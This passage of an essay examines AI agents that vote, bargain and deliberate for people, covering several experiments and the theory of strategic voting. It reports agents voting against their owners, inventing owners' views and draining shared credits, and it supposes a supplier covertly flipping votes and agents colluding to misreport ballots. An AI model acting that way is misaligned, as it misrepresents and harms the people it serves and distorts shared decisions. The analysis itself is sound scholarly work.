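Habermolt's agents often have little evidence about the people they represent, but members of parliament leave years of it. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for individual Swiss lawmakers from parliamentary records covering 2003–2023. A language model read each lawmaker's records and linked every document to the policies in it, the lawmaker's votes and the people those policies would affect. This produced a searchable map of each lawmaker's positions on subjects such as tax and immigration.

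Agents from the same party then discussed twelve projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent had to take the position its lawmaker had actually voted for, so it only supplied reasons and did not have to guess the vote. In each of five rounds, a mediating model wrote four candidate statements. The thesis calls this model the party's digital twin, although it represents an organisation. The agents commented on what was right, missing or distorted in each statement and gave a one-sentence verdict. A program converted the verdicts into ratings from 1 to 5. The mediator then adopted the best-rated statement and used the agents' comments in the next round.

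Gudiño-Rosero sorted the lawmakers into factions to see whether a statement reflected the whole party, and counted a faction as covered if its average rating reached 3.75. The agents' statements often covered more factions than the party's own press releases did, mainly in left-wing and centrist parties.

This comparison favours the agents' statements, because the mediator selected them for high ratings and success was also measured by the agents' ratings. A press office may care more about looking united than about covering every faction. The measure also gives each faction equal weight, so a statement gains as much by satisfying a faction of two as by satisfying one of twenty. Still, anyone can check these agents' claims against a public record, which nobody could do for the nurse.

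### The Stanford legislature

Unlike agents on Habermolt, the thirty Stanford students' agents could offer each other something in return for support. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the class put the agents in a simulated legislature a week after training them. Each agent had 100 tokens and voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Agents could make public statements and pay one another for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software made it vote as agreed, even if it later decided otherwise. Students could read their own agent's reasoning as it ran but could not redirect it or veto its decisions.

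One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least, then spent the tokens on the two he cared about more. He thought it had behaved as he would want a strategic legislator to. Nobody had told it to trade votes like this, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against its owner's wishes on every proposal, failed to make any deals and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal that mattered most to its owner. She wondered whether she had made it clear enough to the agent how strongly she held her view.

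Many agents also paid for votes they already had. The benefit of buying a vote is roughly

(chance of winning with the vote − chance of winning without it) × how much the owner wants to win.

If the other agent already plans to vote the way the buyer wants, the first part is zero unless a rival might buy the vote. Paying a supporter can therefore make sense as insurance, but Hall and colleagues saw no sign that the agents reasoned this way.

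The tokens had no value outside the simulation, so wasting them harmed no one. All the agents ran on the same small model, and the results come from a single session. Stronger models or different rules might produce better bargaining.

Giving agents more time may not help. In an earlier experiment, Hall had agents with conflicting goals divide a pool of tokens and write a constitution as they went. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on procedure.

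### What an agent needs to know before it bargains

The nurse's agent can vote on the garden if it has only her yes or no, but to trade her vote it needs information about how much she cares about the garden compared with whatever she would give up.

Suppose the nurse wants the garden and opposes her neighbour's parking scheme, while he wants the scheme and opposes the garden. A third resident opposes both. If only these three vote, each proposal loses 2–1, but the nurse and her neighbour can pass both by swapping votes. If she gains 5 points from the garden and loses 2 from the scheme, the swap leaves her 3 points better off. If she gains 2 from the garden and loses 5 from the scheme, it leaves her 3 points worse off. Without a swap, she would vote the same way in both cases, so an agent that had learned only her votes could not tell whether the swap would help her.

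A swap can also harm people who had no part in it. Suppose the nurse and her neighbour each gain 3 points from the swap, but the third resident loses 4 on each project. If their points are comparable, the three lose 2 in total, even though both agents served their owners perfectly. If the third resident loses only 2 on each project, they gain 2 in total. The agents would have to know how strongly the third resident felt to tell these cases apart, and they would have little reason to find out.

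Agents should treat some issues as non-negotiable. The nurse might trade her vote on parking but never her vote on closing the clinic at night. If her agent just gives the clinic a very high score, a large enough offer will still outweigh it, so the agent has to store the clinic as a limit that no offer can change. Almost none of the Stanford agents had information about their owners' limits.

### Better models get better prices

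*Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that bargained over real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 69 of its employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised and haggled without consulting them, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. One employee's agent, which had learned his taste but not that he needed only one snowboard, bought him the same model he already owned.

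Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

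People did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A sample this small could easily miss a real preference for the stronger model. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The evidence that weaker agents got worse prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that people didn't notice.

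The effects of unequal agents would be harder to avoid in politics than in trade. Someone who dislikes the price of a bicycle can refuse to trade, but a resident can't opt out of a decision that two other agents have arranged. If the town allowed vote trading, residents with better models might win more often, even though everybody still had one vote. Giving all 19 residents the same model would remove this advantage, but their agents would then be more likely to make the same mistakes.

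### A village budget

In June 2026, agents spent real money for a community at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in California. Edge Esmeralda (2026) had planned to offer an agent to each of more than 500 attendees. In predictions published in advance, it expected agents to start bargaining over things like time slots and support for proposals, and some to adopt strategies their owners wouldn't endorse. It also expected agents to bring more people into community decisions without deepening their involvement much.

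Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a village project that had 239 agents by the end. Residents used them to create 82 AI personas, called Sims, each with written values. The Sims divided $10,000 among 35 proposals, which included a sauna and a trauma-imaging study. In each of ten rounds, they estimated how much good each proposal would do with different amounts of money, and a program used the estimates to allocate $1,000.

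This method can account for how strong people's preferences are. A Sim could report that the first $200 for 3D-printer filament would do a lot of good and the next $200 almost none. But the town still has the problem of comparing utilities, since one Sim may give a higher estimate than another for the same benefit.

The residents did not confirm the final allocation. One said that their Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. The report doesn't measure how often the Sims chose what their owners wanted, or whether the predictions about bargaining came true, but it describes agents that invented personal details and attributed invented ideas to their owners. The agents also used up computing credits that the whole village shared, which no single agent would have done by helping its own user.

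When people did have the final say, they were more selective than their agents. Agents in the village also negotiated introductions between residents. The introductions that agents agreed on typically took them 4.9 seconds to negotiate, but 20 hours passed before both people had said yes. People accepted about a quarter of the introductions put to them (147 of 572). Some may have been too busy, but an agent's agreement was clearly a poor substitute for its owner's.

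### Does the result bind anyone?

Nobody has to obey a statement on Habermolt, and the Stanford votes had no effect outside the class. Anthropic's employees volunteered to exchange real goods, and each deal affected only the people who made it. A decision about the plot, however, would also bind residents who had refused to have an agent. The nurse can authorise an agent to vote for her, but that doesn't give her neighbour a reason to accept the result; the town's procedure has to provide one.

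Lazar and Manuali doubt that a procedure run by agents could supply it, even if the agents predicted people's views well. They argue that democracy does more than turn preferences into decisions. In their view, taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and people can't develop civic virtues by delegating it. People also change their minds by meeting others who disagree. An agent could interview the nurse again whenever her views might have changed, but she would still not have heard her neighbour explain that his daughter can't afford to live in the town. If hearing him would have changed her mind, an agent that accurately represented her current views would vote differently from how she would have voted after the meeting.

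Lazar and Manuali also question whether agents would think as variously as the people they represent. The similar opinions in Habermolt give this worry some support. They add that losers need a transparent procedure if they are to accept defeat. This objection is weaker when agents cast separate ballots that anyone can recount. But residents can't fully inspect how each agent decided its vote, and the losers might reasonably ask whether their neighbours held the views that defeated them.

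The best reply is that most people take no part in most decisions that affect them. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most of the tenants are elsewhere. Without an agent, the absent tenants would usually hear about the increase afterwards. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* adds that people can exchange only about 40 bits of information a second through language, so communities depend on a few people to coordinate everyone else. Lazar and Manuali accept part of this case, agreeing that politicians often represent voters badly and that agents might do better, and they think the experiment is worth running.

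This reply works well for meetings the nurse would never have attended, because she can't lose the benefits of a debate she would have missed anyway. It works less well if having an agent leads people to skip meetings they would otherwise have attended. None of these trials measured whether that happens. Cosmos Institute itself worries that people with agents may read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments.

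Using agents to represent absent residents can also be worse than leaving their seats empty. Suppose five residents come to a council meeting and 14 agents join them. If the agents mostly repeat their model's default view, opinions that no resident holds may outvote the five who came. The council would also see a full turnout, whereas without the agents it would know that it had heard from only five people. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort decisions in this way while making participation look broad.

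The town could ask residents to confirm what their agents decide, but it would have to settle how to treat residents who don't reply. At Habermolt's rate of 8 in 91, fewer than two of the 19 residents would correct an opinion. Counting silence as consent would let almost everything the agents agree on stand, but counting it as refusal might keep the town from ever deciding anything.

The council could instead let agents decide only minor matters, subject to appeal. For the plot, agents could suggest compromises and tell residents about the strongest objections, but the residents themselves would vote. Some would still not vote, but the council would know how many had.

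## Can voters, agents or outsiders manipulate the result?

On the town's 19 ballots, the depot wins the Borda count with 21 points to the garden's 20 and the apartments' 16. Six of the residents rank the garden first, the depot second and the apartments last. If two of them falsely rank the depot last, their favourite, the garden, wins with 20 points to the depot's 19 and the apartments' 18.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

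A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. In symbols, for every resident *i*, every false ranking *R*′ᵢ and every set of ballots from the others, resident *i* must like

*f*(*R*ᵢ, others) at least as much as *f*(*R*′ᵢ, others).

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that hardly any rule passes this test. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, let every voter rank the options in any order, and have at least three options that can win. Under every such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

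In a majority election between two options, a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. If there is a third option, voters can misstate their lower choices to help their favourite.

The trick can backfire if too many people try it:

| Who misreports | Garden | Depot | Apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 21 | 16 |
| Two garden supporters | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Four garden supporters | 20 | 17 | 20 |
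| All six garden supporters | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| All six, and four depot supporters who put the garden last | 16 | 15 | 26 |

In the bottom row, the apartments win easily, although all ten residents who misreported actually like them least. The council could not tell that anything had gone wrong, because no ballot ranks the apartments last any more.

Misreporting can also improve a result. If only first places count, the apartments win with seven votes, while the garden and the depot get six each. Two garden supporters can prevent this by voting for the depot, which twelve residents prefer to the apartments. But if two depot supporters also switch, to the garden, the count is 7–6–6 again and the apartments win.

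### What changes when agents vote

A person who wants to manipulate a vote has to understand the rule, guess how others will vote and calculate which ballot would give them the best result. An agent already has the rule, and with three options it can test all six possible rankings. It can predict the other ballots the same way it predicts its owner's.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, propose a test of how well language models vote strategically. The test uses 600 small elections, half of which a single voter can manipulate. A program finds every ballot that would help that voter, and a ballot chosen at random succeeds in 22% of the elections that can be manipulated. The test also varies the voter's instructions, from voting sincerely to getting the best possible winner. The paper reports results only for baselines such as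 random voting, so it does not yet show how language models would vote.

The nurse could tell her agent to report her ranking or to get her the garden. The agent would be acting as a delegate if it followed either instruction, but only the first makes her ballot a record of what she wants.

Agents that run on the same model may also all find the same way to manipulate the vote. If the six garden supporters' agents each put the depot last to help the garden, without allowing for the others doing the same, the apartments win. Agents that can exchange messages could avoid this by agreeing that only two of them will misreport. The Stanford agents could already sell their votes, so an agreement like this is easy to imagine.

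### A system that strategises for everyone

The town could instead let one trusted system vote strategically for everyone. Participants in any voting procedure may settle into an equilibrium, in which each person's strategy is the best reply to everybody else's. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that, by the revelation principle, a system can reproduce the result if it asks people for their true preferences and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Nobody gains by lying to this system, because it already makes any false report that would have helped them.

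The revelation principle is consistent with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. They asked for a rule under which honesty is best whatever the others do, while the revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is best if the others are honest too. It also doesn't improve the result. If 19 agents voting strategically would have ended up with the apartments, the trusted system will also choose the apartments when given their 19 honest rankings.

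The system also needs information and computing power that a town may not have. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) lists four requirements: the equilibrium, which can be extremely hard to compute; knowledge of what people are likely to want; a trusted party to run everything; and a way for people to communicate their full preferences. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) had already objected to that principle on computational grounds. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives an example in which the principle fails when computation reduces players' payoffs. The players can reach an equilibrium by sending a mediator only the first digits of their private information, whereas the principle would have them report all of it.

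People in politics have probably often not yet formed a preference, so they have to decide how much effort to put into working out what they want, as well as what to report. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* proves an impossibility result for this situation.

Dube argues that AI agents can now supply the four missing requirements, but that they introduce a new question, which is whether people should be honest with their own agents. The answer depends on a simple difference:

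gain from lying to the agent = best result any report could get from it − result of an honest report.

An owner gains nothing by lying to their agent only if the agent, when told the truth, already does the best thing for them that any report could make it do. An agent that ignored its owner completely would also pass this test, so passing it does not make an agent useful.

Suppose the town requires every agent to submit its owner's ranking exactly as stated. The nurse can still help the garden by falsely telling her agent in the interview that she ranks the depot last. If agents may instead change rankings strategically, she can safely tell hers the truth, but the town gets a false ballot. As long as the voting rule rewards misreporting, the town can't remove the incentive to lie from both the interview and the ballot.

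### Telling the agent too little

People can distort a decision without lying, by not bothering to explain what they want. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each choose how much to reveal to an AI representative. The less a person reveals, the more the agent falls back on the model's default assumption:

agent's position = *λ* × person's preference + (1 − *λ*) × default.

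Here *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their preference, plus the effort of explaining themselves. Explaining everything would take infinite effort, so in equilibrium nobody does.

Suppose the nurse and her neighbour are choosing the height of a building, and the model's default is four storeys. In the version that Chen and colleagues simulate, *λ* is the share of information a person reveals, and revealing it carries a penalty of −ln(1 − *λ*). If both want six storeys, each reveals half and relies on the other to do the rest, so the building has five storeys, which neither wanted. If the nurse wants six and her neighbour wants two, each reveals 75% to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The result is four storeys, the same as if neither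 had revealed anything.

Using agents can save the pair effort, but it can never reduce the combined distance between the chosen height and what each of them wants, compared with taking part in person and averaging their true preferences. When both want six storeys, each loses 1 from the wrong height and 0.69 from instructing an agent, so they are better off with agents if the effort of attending in person would be more than 1.69 for each of them. When they disagree, the height is the same either way, and the threshold is 1.39. Delegation is worthwhile for more people when agents are easier to instruct.

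One person can still gain at the other's expense. Suppose the nurse wants seven storeys and her neighbour wants four. If they meet in person, they settle on 5.5. If agents act for them, he says nothing, because the default already suits him. She reveals about 81%, and the building has 5.2 storeys on average. This is worrying for politics, because people whose views match the model's default would get more of what they want with less effort.

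The model covers two people and a single scale, and assumes that both answer truthfully. Averaging gives them a good reason to lie, since the nurse could ask for a skyscraper to get seven storeys.

### Rules that are harder to manipulate

The town can remove that incentive by using the median. In the earlier example, seven residents wanted two storeys, five wanted four and seven wanted six, so both the average and the median are four. If one resident who wants six claims to want 25, the average rises to five, but the median stays at four. Claiming to want fewer than four could only move the median further from six.

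The theorem doesn't apply to the median because the median has to work only for single-peaked preferences, not every possible ranking. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and it can't be used to choose among apartments, a depot and a garden, because these options have no natural order.

Other strategy-proof rules also have drawbacks. The town could put only two options to a majority vote, but whoever chose the two would have much of the power. It could let one randomly drawn ballot decide, but that would leave the result to chance.

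A town could also accept that manipulation is possible and choose a rule that makes it difficult. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, 2024) trained over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight rules in elections with 5–21 voters. Each network received one voter's preferences but only partial information about the other ballots, such as the number of first-place votes for each option or the head-to-head margins. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count well but did poorly against instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes. Yet a voter who knew every ballot could often benefit from manipulating instant runoff. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect the Condorcet winner if there is one.

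Instant runoff may be less safe once agents can predict their neighbours' ballots, since much of its resistance to manipulation came from the networks' lack of information about other ballots. Rules that elect Condorcet winners can also be manipulated. The garden beats both other options 10–9 on the sincere ballots, so it wins under the Schulze method. If two of the four residents who rank the depot first and the garden second put the garden last instead, the apartments beat the garden 11–8. This creates a cycle, and the Schulze method picks the depot.

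### Raters with an agenda

People who rate a chatbot's answers for training can also misreport their preferences. Training on pooled comparisons can act as a Borda count, so a rater could help a favourite answer by marking down its closest rival, even in comparisons with much worse answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one recent training method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

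Making the training strategy-proof can make its results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method can, in the worst case, produce a result only 1/*k* as good as the best one. For example, suppose 19 raters each value a different answer at 1, the others' favourites at 0, and one shared answer at 0.99. A method that follows one rater avoids manipulation but gives an average value of about 0.05.

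Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to misreport. It estimates separately how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. The gain from misreporting shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that training can adjust every feature independently, much as the town can choose a building's height without changing anything else. That seems doubtful for a chatbot, since an answer that gives both sides of an argument will usually be longer.

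Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honest ratings, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical. Their own results concern worst cases, so they don't show how often real raters misreport.

### Fake residents and shared models

Outsiders may find it easier to invent voters than to persuade real ones. One fake resident who ranks the garden first, the apartments second and the depot last would give the garden a 22–21 win in the Borda count. Two fake depot supporters would reverse the garden's 10–9 lead in the head-to-head vote. A person used to have to write a fake participant's opinions, but a language model can now write them and answer follow-up questions.

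Unlike a town, an open website has no electoral roll to check names against. One alternative is proof of personhood, which aims to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites research that combines it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact without revealing anything else. Such a check could limit each person to one agent, but it couldn't show whether that person had sold control of the agent to someone else.

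Text written to mislead an AI mediator can also sway the statements it produces, and Gudiño-Rosero tested defences against this in the 2026 thesis.

A company that supplies the agents could change the result without creating fake voters. Suppose 52% of a city's 10,000 voters want the garden, and one company's model runs 6,000 of their agents, with the same split of opinion. If all the agents would otherwise vote correctly, the company can make the garden lose by switching one in 15 of the garden votes it controls. Few voters would suspect anything, since agents make accidental errors more often than that. The city could compare how often agents vote wrongly for supporters of each option, but it would have to question several hundred supporters of each to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

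### Popular delegates

Liquid democracy can concentrate power without deception. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) reports that a few "super voters" gathered a large share of the delegations on the online platform LiquidFeedback, and that a small group of delegates controls most of the voting power in DAOs.

Whether delegation leads to better decisions depends on how people choose their delegates. Li and Pournaras review theoretical work showing that delegation isn't guaranteed to beat direct voting, and that accuracy can fall when a few delegates collect most of the votes. Suppose the town must judge whether the apartments would lower rents, and each of the 19 residents has an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority vote would be right about 81% of the time. If everyone delegates to one expert who is right 70% of the time, the town's accuracy falls to 70%, even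 though the expert is more accurate than anyone else. But if people choose delegates independently and only slightly favour more competent ones, delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting.

Concentrating votes in a few delegates also makes elections fragile. Across eighteen DAOs, delegates voted on only about a third of proposals on average, and when a delegate doesn't vote, many people's votes can go uncast. Well-known delegates are easy to target. Members of the 2016 US Electoral College received death threats, and two resigned instead of voting.

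Li and Pournaras propose hiding who has delegated to whom until voting closes, so that people can't follow the crowd and vote buyers can't check what they have bought. Publishing the delegations afterwards lets anyone audit the count, but it gives up ballot secrecy. In simulations based on a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, the most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when they were hidden and 64% when they were visible and people strongly followed the crowd. The 64% figure is not a forecast, because it assumes how strongly people follow the crowd, which is unknown.

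Voters could also name backup delegates and submit their own ballot, to be used if all their delegates fail to vote. When the most popular 30% of delegates dropped out, a system with one delegate per person lost 30% of all votes, even with hidden delegations. With backups and personal ballots, the loss was 2.7%.

However, when delegates voted according to their own preferences, the budget matched the whole group's wishes slightly less well than if the people who delegated to them had abstained. The match was closer when delegates cast the average ballot of everyone they represented, but with hidden delegations they would not know whose preferences to average.

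Personal agents each vote for a single person, but Li and Pournaras warn that if many voters rely on the same model, a single failure or bias affects all their votes. The company behind the model is then in much the same position as a super voter. Backup ballots would help if its agents stopped working on election day, but not if they cast biased votes.
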